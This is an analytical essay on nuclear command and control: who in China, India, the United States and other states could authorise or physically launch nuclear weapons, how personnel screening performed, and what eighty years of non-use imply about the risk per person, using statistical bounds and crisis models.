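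Officially, the Politburo and the Central Military Commission must jointly authorise nuclear use in China. Xi Jinping leads both. The commission had seven members after the 2022 party congress, but by early 2026 removals and investigations of generals had left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, so Zhang was the only other commission member who could share in the decision.

In ChinaTalk's *China's Nuclear Shadow*, an interview about her book on Chinese strategy, the political scientist Fiona Cunningham explained that China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is a civilian policy that military leaders have no power to change. Even civilian leaders would find it hard to alter because it came from Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping. China's missile force debated adding conditions to the pledge in the early 2000s. The leaked teaching materials from that time discuss threats to lower the nuclear threshold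 but include no plan for striking first if the threats failed. Michael Horowitz, who took part in the interview, doubted that the pledge would hold if Xi Jinping thought his government's survival was at stake.

China traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles, possibly under a separate command, so a missile crew alone had no nuclear weapon to fire. One development weakening this safeguard is a move towards launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an enemy launch but before the warheads land. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of a Pentagon report from that December, Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre can receive the alert within three to four minutes. A force that plans to react this quickly has to keep at least some warheads on its missiles, in the custody of the crews.

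The other is the submarine force. China's submarines must carry their warheads on patrol if they are to deter anyone there. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) argued that Beijing might have to choose between tight central control and some autonomy for submarine crews, perhaps including predelegated authority, and that such autonomy would raise the risk of an unauthorised launch. In a survey of possible arrangements that Lewis and Tertrais cite, David Logan suggested that the navy might run the submarines while the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, kept control of the missiles and warheads aboard. A launch would then require both services to cooperate, although their officers would still be on the same boat.

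Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* described a command system that served mainly the land-based missiles. Her book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) explains why that system does not extend easily to the sea. If an attack cuts communications on land, the central command can send teams to deliver launch orders in person, but it cannot send them to a submerged submarine. She concludes that predelegation to submarines "cannot be ruled out" and that, if it exists, it is probably among the most closely guarded secrets of China's nuclear forces.

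Cunningham's argument shows that China has a motive to predelegate launch authority, but no one has produced evidence that it has done so. Its leaders have an equally strong motive not to, because the Communist Party has always been anxious to control its armed forces, and the recent removals suggest that Xi does not trust his generals. A lock that needs a code from shore would let him send armed submarines on patrol without relying on their captains' loyalty, but if an attack destroyed Beijing, the submarines might be unable to launch their missiles.

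### India goes to sea, and Narang's claim

India's Department of Atomic Energy and defence research organisation used to keep the nuclear warheads, while the armed forces had the missiles and aircraft. A military unit therefore could not have launched a nuclear weapon without the help of civilian scientists. By 2017, however, India's joint military doctrine described the Strategic Forces Command as controlling all the warheads and delivery systems.

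India's old practice of storing its weapons in separate parts is impossible on submarines on deterrent patrol, which have to carry complete weapons. India commissioned its first missile submarine, *Arihant*, in 2016, announced its first deterrent patrol in November 2018 and commissioned a second boat, *Arighaat*, in August 2024. A former head of the Strategic Forces Command has said that two people must authorise a release at every level, but India is not on Lewis and Tertrais's list of countries known to have coded locks. It is therefore unclear whether an Indian crew, like a British one, could launch without a code from shore.

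The political scientist Vipin Narang claims that the leaders of every nuclear-armed state eventually give up the sole ability to use its weapons, and that states differ only in when this happens. Scholars had usually followed Feaver in contrasting "assertive" states, whose leaders keep physical control, with "delegative" ones, which rely on officers to obey. Narang treats these more as stages that any arsenal passes through. To have a usable weapon, a leader has to give other people the weapon and any code it needs.

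American army units in Cold War Europe were able to fire nuclear weapons on their own even in peacetime, because they had received complete weapons without locks. British crews gain that ability each time a missile submarine leaves port, and Indian crews may now do so too. Pakistani units would probably gain it during a crisis, when Pakistan moved weapons towards the front. American submarine crews today normally gain it only when the launch order arrives, but even before then the president does not have sole ability to launch, because headquarters staffs hold the codes.

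Narang is right that the ability to launch has to pass to others eventually. States differ, however, not "only in when" they pass it on but also in how many people receive it and whether the leader can take it back. Britain gives it to one submarine crew at a time, whereas the United States once gave it to units all over Western Europe. These two differences affect the number of potential launchers at least as much as timing does.

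The number of people able to launch a nuclear weapon still depends on when they are counted. Outside a crisis, few people in Pakistan, and perhaps few in China, would be able to launch one. A week into a war, many more might have gained that ability, at a time when false alarms and broken communications were most likely.

### Keeping the decision human

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. The Lima statement was the first of its kind that China had joined the United States in making, but it was one sentence long, was not legally binding and included no means of checking compliance.

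It clearly excludes a system that would launch without human approval, like the automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet leaders rejected. Whether it excludes a person approving a launch because a computer reported incoming missiles is much less clear. The American policy of 2022 went further on this point by also promising human involvement in actions critical to informing the president's decision.

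The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that national positions on human control remained unclear and that states had no shared definitions of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". In May 2026 the US State Department said that it had proposed working groups with Russia, China, Britain and France to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*. The proposed groups do not include India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

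## A count of the people who could have used a nuclear weapon

In the mid-1980s one American, the president, had full authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and about 120,000 had access to them. The physician Herbert Abrams gives the second figure in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986). Neither number is much help in working out who could have started a nuclear war. The 120,000 include guards and storekeepers who could not have fired anything, and a count of one leaves out the submarine crews who could have launched without a code from shore. Four narrower counts are more useful:

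- people with full authority, who can order nuclear use in any circumstances
- people with predelegated authority, who can order it only in stated emergencies
- people able to use a weapon alone
- the smallest groups able to use one together

For the last two, a person or group counts as able if they could have deliberately caused a nuclear explosion with no codes beyond those they already held and without anyone else's knowing help. They could still have relied on the many people who would have helped without realising that anything was wrong, such as a sailor holding a submarine at launch depth or a missile crew obeying a false order in the correct format. A headquarters staff that holds the launch codes therefore counts as able, although it has no weapons.

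Possessing a nuclear weapon is not enough to be counted. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) describes a 2007 incident in which an Air Force crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they were nuclear.

### Why groups are usually the right unit

Where the two-person rule held, counting individuals gives far too high a number. A Minuteman squadron had 50 missiles and five launch centres, with two officers on duty in each centre. A launch took four officers in two centres, and any other centre could send a command to stop it, according to *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams 1991). The ten officers on duty could therefore form two separate groups of four, with one crew left over. The 1,000 Minuteman missiles were divided into 20 squadrons, which makes 40 groups.

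According to Blair, a single crew's vote would also launch the whole squadron after a delay of at least half an hour, provided that no other surviving crew vetoed it. On that basis, each of the 100 launch centres was an able group of two, but only if the other four crews in its squadron were dead or did nothing. In peacetime, those crews would have had at least half an hour to notice the vote and veto it.

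Some groups had to include people from separate organisations, which made collusion harder. As late as 1969, National Guard units manned more than half of the active air-defence missile sites in the continental United States. Their members did not work for the Defense Department, so they could not have custody of the warheads. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) records that a federal detachment at each site controlled access to the arming plug.

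Individuals are the right unit to count where the two-person rule did not hold or could not work. The clearest case is a pilot flying a single-seat aircraft with an unlocked weapon. Another is the Minuteman at Malmstrom that one person could have launched in October 1962.

### Estimates for five years

The table covers all nuclear-armed states, though the evidence is much better for American forces than for any others. The 1962 figures are for 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban crisis, while the other columns describe an ordinary day. Part of the fall after 1962 therefore comes from comparing a crisis with peacetime.

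| | 1950 | 1962 | 1975 | 1990 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with full authority | 2 | 3 | 5–6 | 5–9 | 9 |
| People with predelegated authority | 0–1 | 7–60 | 1–60 | 1–60 | 0–30 |
| People able to use a weapon alone | 0 | 3–600 | 0–100 | 0–50 | 0–10 |
| Smallest groups able to use one together | 0–5 | 400–3,000 | 120–700 | 25–300 | 4–30 |

The next table shows the main inputs. "Documented" means that the number comes from a record or a participant, and "estimated" means that it was calculated or judged from such numbers. For inputs marked "unknown", the range is little more than a guess.

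| Year | Input | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Men in one bomb assembly team | 77 | Documented |
| 1950 | Groups able to seize, assemble and deliver a bomb | 0–5 | Estimated |
| 1962 | Commanders Eisenhower expected to read his instructions | 6–7 | Documented |
| 1962 | Commanders of numbered fleets, armies and air forces with delegated authority | 0–50 | Estimated |
| 1962 | Nuclear-armed interceptors sent to other airfields | 161 | Documented |
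| 1962 | Pilots of other single-seat aircraft on nuclear alert | 100–400 | Estimated |
| 1962 | Crews of loaded American strategic bombers | 65–1,400 | Estimated |
| 1962 | Long-range missile crews and submarine crews | 50–200 | Estimated |
| 1962 | Army, naval and tactical air units with unlocked weapons | 300–1,200 | Estimated |
| 1975 | American and British missile submarines at sea | 28 | Estimated |
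| 1975 | Minuteman groups | 40–100 | Estimated |
| 1975 | Crews of Titan missiles and alert bombers without an effective lock | 0–180 | Estimated |
| 1975 | American ships and attack submarines with unlocked weapons | 50–250 | Estimated |
| 1975 | Soviet, French and Chinese crews needing no code | 0–150 | Unknown |
| 1990 | American and British missile submarines at sea | 21 | Estimated |
| 1990 | Other American and British crews with unlocked weapons | 0–150 | Estimated |
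| 1990 | Soviet and other crews needing no code | 0–100 | Unknown |
| 2026 | British missile submarines on patrol | 1 | Documented |
| 2026 | Headquarters holding launch codes | 3–10 | Estimated |
| 2026 | Indian, Pakistani, North Korean and other units needing no code | 0–20 | Unknown |

The row for full authority is the most certain. Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, cites a 2015 Air Force doctrine document under which an American order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the forces, bypassing the secretary of defense. Where a state's rules may require two or three people to agree, as in Russia and Israel, the group counts as one person, because requiring more people to agree does not add anyone who could start a war alone. The range for 1990 depends on whether one counts Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa, whose arsenals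 were undeclared.

The range for predelegated authority in 1962 runs from the handful of commanders Eisenhower had in mind to everyone his 1957 authorisation might have covered. It also allows for the head of Britain's bomber force and the four Soviet submarine captains near Cuba, if they really had oral permission to fire. The lower figure for 1975 and 1990 counts one person, the North American air-defence commander, though others almost certainly had predelegated authority too. Most of the people in the 2026 range, including British submarine captains and North Korean officers, could act only after an attack.

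Ellsberg's account of delegation in the Pacific would raise the 1962 figure. According to Abrams, the American armed services had 722 units with nuclear capability in 1980. If one officer in each had believed, like the major at Kunsan, that he could launch his weapons in an emergency, several hundred people would have held or assumed such authority. This is an upper limit because Ellsberg described only the Pacific. The number of units in 1962 may also have been different.

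The number of people able to act alone in 1962 depends mostly on whether one counts those under armed guard. The low figure of three includes at least two F-102 pilots in the air near Alaska and one officer at Malmstrom. The high figure adds interceptor pilots at their dispersal airfields and allied and American pilots on alert, all of whom were on the ground and would have had to get past someone first. By 1975 bombs on alert in Europe generally had coded locks, so those who might still have acted alone were mainly air-defence pilots. The United States still had 16 interceptor squadrons with nuclear missions in 1981. If each kept four aircraft ready, 64 pilots could have been alone with a nuclear weapon after take-off.

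The number of groups that could have used a nuclear weapon depends heavily on locks. Minuteman crews leave the count in 1977, when they began to need a code from higher command, and American submarine crews leave it in the 1990s. Around 2019 the United States still had more than 500 missiles with over 1,000 warheads on alert, according to Rudesill's *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, but almost none of their crews could have fired them without a code from someone else.

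All these figures are for posts filled at one moment, but people rotated through them. Each American missile submarine had two crews, for example, so at least twice as many people held such a position over a year.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

Since the early 1960s the Pentagon has screened the people who work with its nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program. A candidate goes through a background investigation, a review of medical and personnel records, and an interview with a certifying official, usually the commander. Supervisors and colleagues are then supposed to keep watching for signs of trouble. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's audit office, explains that people in "critical" posts have both access to weapons and technical knowledge of them, while those in "controlled" posts have only access.

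Abrams published the yearly totals from Pentagon reports. A selection shows how the programme shrank:

| Year | People certified | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

From 1975 to 1990 the services removed people 66,133 times. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of the removals. Mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable accounted for 20 per cent. Courts-martial, convictions and contempt for authority made up 16 per cent, poor attitude 15 per cent, alcohol abuse about 10 per cent and negligence 8 per cent.

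Abrams attributes the smaller headcount to fewer weapons, fewer storage sites and more automated security, which reduced the need for guards. The removal rate fell because drug use dropped sharply across the services after the military introduced drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981.

The programme is much smaller now. Abrams counts 53,255 people in the Air Force programme at the end of 1984. By 2012 there were a little more than 12,000, according to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014). Recent removal figures are harder to find. Under rules issued in July by the Department of the Navy (2025), every service member in the programme takes a drug test at least once a year. Anyone who tests positive is taken off nuclear duty during the investigation, and permanently removed from the programme if it confirms unlawful use. Navy units report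 their numbers each year to the office that runs the Navy's submarine missiles.

The certified headcount is far larger than the number of people able to use a weapon. It also includes people in command-and-control posts, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). Even if 300 groups could have used a weapon in 1990, all of them American and each with seven members, they would have had about 2,100 people on duty, or 3 per cent of those certified.

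### What the removals mean

Everyone the services removed had already passed the screening, and most had presumably worked with nuclear weapons until somebody noticed a problem. The share of people removed over a whole tour of duty was higher than the yearly rate. Abrams calculated that, at the average rate for 1975 to 1984, about 18 per cent of people who served four years would have lost their certification.

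The worst known cases came from Bangor, the submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people were in the programme. In January 1989 a marine shot himself in a guard tower there. That July police arrested a fire-control technician from the submarine *Alaska* for murdering an elderly couple. In January 1990 another fire-control technician, from the *Michigan*, killed three people and then himself. Both technicians had critical posts and would have helped to carry out a launch order. GAO reported that the second technician's colleagues knew he carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and said he had no problem with killing anyone. None of this had reached the officials responsible for certifying him.

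According to the 1990 figures, the programme removed 1,900 people over a year. Abrams concluded that at least that many unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, but this does not follow. If each had been unreliable for six months before anyone acted, about 950 would have been serving at a given moment. Many were also poor workers or marijuana users who posed little danger of firing a weapon. But the figures leave out everyone the programme missed, and the Bangor cases show that it could miss a great deal.

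Removals are also evidence that the safeguard works. A programme that certified 120,000 mostly young people and never removed any would be more alarming than one that removed 5,000 a year. The fall in the removal rate from 5 to 3 per cent could therefore reflect either a healthier force or less vigilance. Abrams considered this and found no evidence of laxer enforcement.

The two-person rule limits the harm that one unreliable person can do, but it works best when unreliable people are scattered at random, and they may not be. In one Army nuclear missile battalion, drug dealers told investigators that 125 other soldiers in the unit were users. Of these, 23 were in the reliability programme and stayed in it because investigators lacked hard evidence. Two officers on a shift together could easily both have been users, and each would have had a reason not to report the other. Dumas (2001) argues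 more generally that moving responsibility from individuals to groups does not by itself protect against error, illness or malevolence.

The Pentagon's directive described screening as a peacetime programme whose procedures might be impractical in war, so screening might also lapse when it mattered most. Other countries publish much less about their screening. According to Abrams, Britain in 1991 did not screen its nuclear personnel beyond the normal checks for military service.

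### The case for a low count

Those who think very few people could have started a nuclear war mostly define ability by how the system works in practice. On this view, a missile officer who can physically turn a key is not a potential nuclear actor, because he and his partner have trained for years to turn their keys only on a valid order. A former Air Force chief of staff called the chance of a long-range missile launch without the president's authorisation "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". Rowan, who quotes him, found no known near miss involving an unauthorised launch.

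Predelegated authority hardly adds to this count, because it took effect only in an emergency and, as far as anyone knows, the conditions for using it have never arisen. Outside such an emergency, a commander who held Eisenhower's instructions had no right to fire. Strictly speaking, then, on any day since 1950 between two and nine people have been entitled to order nuclear use.

This describes authority well but is a weaker guide to danger. Commanders had to judge for themselves whether the emergency had arisen, so a mistaken commander could have launched just as he would have in a real attack. The Air Force chief's remark concerns long-range missiles, which had some of the tightest controls, and does not apply to a pilot alone with a nuclear air-to-air missile. Rowan's finding also depends on how one classifies B-59. If Savitsky called for his nuclear torpedo and had no permission to use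 it, he had at least begun an unauthorised launch.

### The case for a high count

The case for a high count usually rests on whether outsiders could have prevented a launch. Abrams wrote in 1986 that the Navy could not have stopped a determined submarine crew from launching. Blair makes a similar argument about the missile crews who needed no unlock code before 1977. Both claim only that the crews could have launched, not that they were likely to.

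Ellsberg used another definition, counting officers who, like the major he described at Kunsan, had the weapons and believed they were allowed to use them. Because there is so little evidence of such beliefs below fleet level, his account supports a wide range of estimates better than a high one.

The journalist Eric Schlosser argued in *Command and Control* (2013) that the danger was much greater than officials admitted. Blair's review praised the book's research and highlighted a document listing at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Those incidents are mostly evidence about accidents. In 1980 a maintenance worker in Arkansas dropped a tool that punctured a missile's fuel tank, and the explosion threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Including people like him, who could have caused a nuclear explosion by accident, raises the count towards the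 120,000 with access, but he could not have used the weapon deliberately.

Schlosser also wrote that the alert rules then in force authorized the American fighter pilots over Alaska in October 1962 to fire their nuclear missiles at Soviet aircraft. Blair found this surprising and pointed out that the book cites no source for it. If Schlosser is right, those pilots had both predelegated authority and the ability to fire alone, a combination no one else in the table is known to have had.

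Even for a single submarine, estimates differed because they counted different things. The Navy said a launch required at least 30 people, and critics gave a lower number. The Navy's figure makes sense as a count of everyone whose work was needed, but an unauthorised launch required the consent of only the five to seven people who had to know the order was false.

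## What decades of non-use say about risk per person

Nobody in any of these counts has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945, so a higher count implies a lower average risk per person. It does not imply that the world was safer, because the overall record is the same eighty years without nuclear use whether there were nine actors or 9,000.

### From one actor to many

Suppose that *n* actors can each use a nuclear weapon, where an actor is either one person or the smallest group able to act together. Suppose also that each has the same chance *p* of doing so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back for a year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and for *t* years it is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ. The chance of at least one use is therefore

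1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

The exponent *nt* is the number of actor-years. If nine actors each have a one in 10,000 chance per year, the chance of at least one use in 40 years is 3.5%. With 1,000 such actors, it is 98%. For 1,000 actors to have an even chance of going 40 years without any use, each one's yearly chance would have to be about one in 58,000.

### What a clean record can rule out

Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has never gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication they have not seen in *N* operations could still have a true rate of up to 3/*N*. This limit, known as the rule of three, is roughly the highest risk at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ᴺ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a value close to 3/*N* when *N*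 is above about 30.

The nuclear-armed states have accumulated about 500 state-years, so the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6% per state per year. If 1,000 people or groups could have used a nuclear weapon during 40 years of the Cold War, they accumulated 40,000 actor-years, and the bound is 0.0075% per actor per year, or about one in 13,000. Drawing straight lines between the estimates of how many groups could have used one in 1950, 1962, 1975, 1990 and 2026 gives between 7,000 and 55,000 actor-years, so 40,000 is a reasonable but rather high round figure.

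Unlike the bound on each actor's chance, the bound on the total yearly hazard does not depend on the number of actors, *n*. The total yearly hazard is the chance that anyone uses a nuclear weapon in a year, given that nobody has so far. It is roughly *n* times each actor's chance, so its upper bound is *n* × 3/(*nt*), or 3/*t*.

| Who counts as an actor | Years observed | Actor-years | Upper bound per actor per year | Upper bound on total yearly hazard |
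|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 80 | 80 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| States, about six on average | 80 | 500 | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 people or groups | 80 | 80,000 | 0.0038% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 people or groups | 40 | 40,000 | 0.0075% | 7.5% |

If new documents proved Ellsberg right about the majors and colonels in the Pacific, the upper bound on risk per person would fall, but the bound on total risk would not change. The number of people matters more for future risk. If it falls from 1,000 to 10 and each person's risk stays the same, the total risk falls about a hundredfold.

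The bound per person also applies only to the average. A combined yearly hazard of 3.8% could come from 1,000 equally risky people, or from 999 who would never fire and one with a 3.8% chance of firing each year.

### Upper bounds and best guesses

The rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials, gives a figure close to a worst case and can be badly misleading as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%. But the older agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a doctor who started from that figure might reasonably put the new agent's risk at about 0.02%.

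The doctor's starting belief is called a prior. Priors usually matter less as data accumulate, but Winkler and colleagues found that they matter a great deal when the event has never happened. Even the standard priors for expressing ignorance give different estimates. If every value of the total yearly nuclear hazard between 0 and 100% seemed equally likely at the start, 80 years without use would give a best guess of 1.2% a year. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.6%.

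Any estimate of risk per person has to rest partly on what is known about the officers. Suppose someone in 1960 thought a typical officer with a nuclear weapon was equally likely to have any yearly chance of firing it, from 0 to 100%, and assumed that 1,000 officers all had the same chance. He would have been 99.9% sure that at least one of them would fire within a year. Nobody believed that, because people already knew that officers were trained and screened, worked in pairs and had no wish to start a war. The decades without nuclear use mainly rule out the higher estimates of that risk.

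### If people act only in crises

These figures are all calculated as if actors decide independently and the risk is about the same every year. In practice, hardly anyone has a reason to fire on an ordinary day, but on 27 October 1962 a great many people had a reason at the same time.

A simple model captures this. Each year there is a chance *c* of a severe crisis. In a crisis, each of *n* actors has a chance *q* of using a weapon, and outside crises nobody does. The yearly risk is

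*c* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one person fires once a crisis has begun. It cannot exceed one, so the yearly risk cannot exceed *c*, however many people there are.

A plausible value for *c* is 2%. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses 2% as the most likely yearly chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia, which amounts to counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in 50 years. If *q* is 0.1%, each person's chance of firing in a given year is 2% of 0.1%, or one in 50,000. The table compares the crisis model with people who carry the same individual risk but act independently.

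| Number of actors | Yearly risk if they act only in crises | Yearly risk if they act independently | Effective number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.26% | 1.98% | 636 |
| 10,000 | 2.00% | 18.1% | 1,010 |

The last column gives the number of independent, equally risky actors who would produce the same total hazard as the linked ones. This number cannot go much above 1/*q*, which is 1,000 here. If one person in a thousand would fire in a crisis, somebody among 10,000 people almost certainly will, so adding another 10,000 makes almost no difference.

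Unequal risks also reduce the effective number of actors. If one person has a 1% chance per year of starting a nuclear war and 999 others each have a one in a million chance, the total is about 1.1% per year, equivalent to 1.1 people with the first person's risk.

In the crisis model, only crises provide evidence about *q*, because quiet years bear only on *c*. If 1,000 actors were able to fire in October 1962 and none did, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.3% on *q*. But if *q* was 0.3%, there was a 95% chance that at least one of them would fire. Surviving one such crisis therefore rules out almost nothing about how dangerous it was.

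The 2% ceiling depends on nobody firing in calm periods. In Barrett and colleagues' model of leaders responding to false alarms, allowing launches in calm periods too doubled the average yearly risk. The ceiling also depends on *c* staying fixed as *n* grows, and it may not. Khrushchev's deployment to Cuba both put nuclear weapons in more hands and caused the crisis. In PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026), expert forecasters identified forward deployment of American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific as the largest factor increasing the risk of escalation with China.

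### Well-meaning people who misjudge

An officer might fire because he sincerely believes he should. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) analyses groups in which everyone wants what is best for all and anyone can act alone. Each person estimates the value of the act with some random error. A harmful act goes ahead if one person overestimates its value badly enough, which becomes more likely as the group grows. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

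If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for one year of nuclear risk. When the harm equals one standard deviation of people's errors, each person has a 16% chance of misjudging it, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

Starting a nuclear war is a much clearer case. If its harm is four times the standard deviation of people's errors in judging it, about one person in 32,000 would mistake it for a benefit. Even so, a group of 1,000 people would have a 3% chance of including such a person, and a group of 10,000 would have a 27% chance. The errors are likely to be larger in a crisis. An officer who thinks his country is already under nuclear attack is deciding whether to retaliate, and may not realise he would be starting the war.

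The two-person rule weakens the curse. In the example with a 16% error rate, if four pairs replace the four individuals and the members of each pair err independently, the chance of action falls from about 50% to under 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves give a good reply to the curse. A rational person would notice that his choice matters only if nobody else acts. In that case everyone else has presumably looked at the evidence and decided against acting, so he should distrust his own judgment that acting is right. Sensible bidders at an auction likewise offer less than their own estimate, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated most. In one version of the model, four people do best if each acts only when his estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero.

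This reasoning does not fully remove the problem. If everyone became so cautious that nobody ever acted, nobody could learn anything from other people's restraint, and a confident person would again have reason to go ahead. Suppose 15 people each judge correctly 75% of the time, the act is as likely to be good as bad, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In the stable outcome, someone with a favourable impression acts about 15% of the time. If the act is harmful, someone then carries it out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone simply follows their own impression. Adding more people hardly changes the 43%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can manage such calculations.

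The reply also requires each person to know that others could have acted and chose not to. Savitsky, cut off from Moscow, could not know that. Eisenhower's commanders could use most of their advance authority only when they could not reach the president, so they too might have known little about what others had decided.

Another solution in the paper is to let one member of the group decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest. Sole presidential authority is a rule of this kind. It removes the extra risk of having many judges, as long as the others obey it, but it doesn't protect against the president's own bad judgement. Predelegation brings back some of the extra risk, because several commanders must each judge whether the emergency has arisen.

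### Survivorship bias

A more basic objection is that the record of non-use is worthless because nobody would be here to study it if a nuclear war had happened. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argued that the Earth's survival cannot show that planet-destroying events are rare, since observers exist only in places that have escaped them. Some people explain the absence of nuclear war in the same way.

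The observer-selection argument does not apply to most kinds of nuclear use. If B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo or an F-102 pilot had fired a nuclear missile over the Bering Strait, billions of people would have been alive the next day to record it. Observer selection could explain only the absence of a war large enough to leave few or no observers.

Even for such a war, the argument is probably wrong. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that whether they could have had different evidence does not matter in itself. He compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. In the first, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow the diet, so the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack is almost no evidence that it works. In the second, the researcher picks ten people at random in their youth,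 and all of them reach 100, which is good evidence for the diet. The centenarians in both groups have necessarily survived, but only in the first study were they chosen because they had. Thomas concludes that humanity's long survival is real evidence that fatal events are rare.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* describes two kinds of world, equally likely at the outset. In one, a cold war has a 10% chance of ending in extinction. If the chance in the other is 90%, survival is nine times as likely in the safer world, and a survivor should be 90% confident of living there. Someone who gave survival no weight as evidence would remain at 50%.

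*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, an online essay, argues that if people's existence explains why there was no nuclear war, then their knowledge that King George VI had five siblings equally explains why he did not have six. A commenter objected that a nuclear war would change the number of people able to ask the question, while an extra prince would not. That difference is real, but Thomas answers the objection by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth and would exist whatever happened there. The Martian should learn as much from the Earth's survival as people on Earth do.

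Selection bias is a more serious problem for near misses. A nuclear explosion in war would be very hard to hide, but a government can keep a false alarm or a disobedient crew secret for decades. Most known cases come from the United States, which has declassified far more than China, Pakistan or Israel.

### From one detonation to a war

All the bounds so far concern the use of a single weapon. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman separates this from full-scale war by dividing the path to war into four steps: an event that could cause a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war.

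The chance that a nuclear shot leads to war depends on who fires. If a shot by an air-defence pilot has a 1% chance of leading to war and an all-out attack ordered by a president is almost certain to, 100 pilots add about as much risk as one president who is as likely to fire as each pilot. The effective number of actors is smaller for war than for a single detonation because so many of the people able to fire alone had defensive weapons.

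No statistics exist for the last step, since nobody has ever used a nuclear weapon against a country that could retaliate with its own. Expert opinion is the main substitute, and experts disagree widely. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 specialists and skilled forecasters considered imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of crossing each of a series of thresholds, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. The study found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty", partly because participants disagreed about whether anyone could control escalation after first use. But they generally agreed that the United States was unlikely to respond to a nuclear test or demonstration with a detonation of its own.

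*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey of 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Respondents estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and how various events would change that estimate. The median estimate stayed the same if there were an accidental detonation, but tripled if Russia and NATO went to war.

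These answers suggest that many experts expect a lone, unexplained explosion to stay isolated. They are less reassuring about a nuclear weapon fired at enemy forces during a crisis. If B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo, Kennedy would have had no quick way to learn that Moscow had not ordered it.

### Published estimates of the yearly risk

A count of years without nuclear use leaves out the near misses. Hellman's chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains how engineers use partial failures to assess risk, with Concorde as an example. Concorde had no fatal crash until 2000, so an analyst who looked only at crashes would have seen no warning before then. But its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of other airliners, and more than 10% of its tyre failures had pierced a fuel tank. In the 2000 crash, a tyre failure again pierced a fuel tank, and a fire followed.

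Hellman first applied the method to a new crisis over Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports his inputs: a 6% chance per year of an event that could start such a crisis, a 33% chance that the event becomes a major crisis, and a 10 to 50% chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying them gives 0.2 to 1% a year. In a later chapter, Hellman recalls the lower end of the last range as 1%, which would lower the minimum to 0.02% a year.

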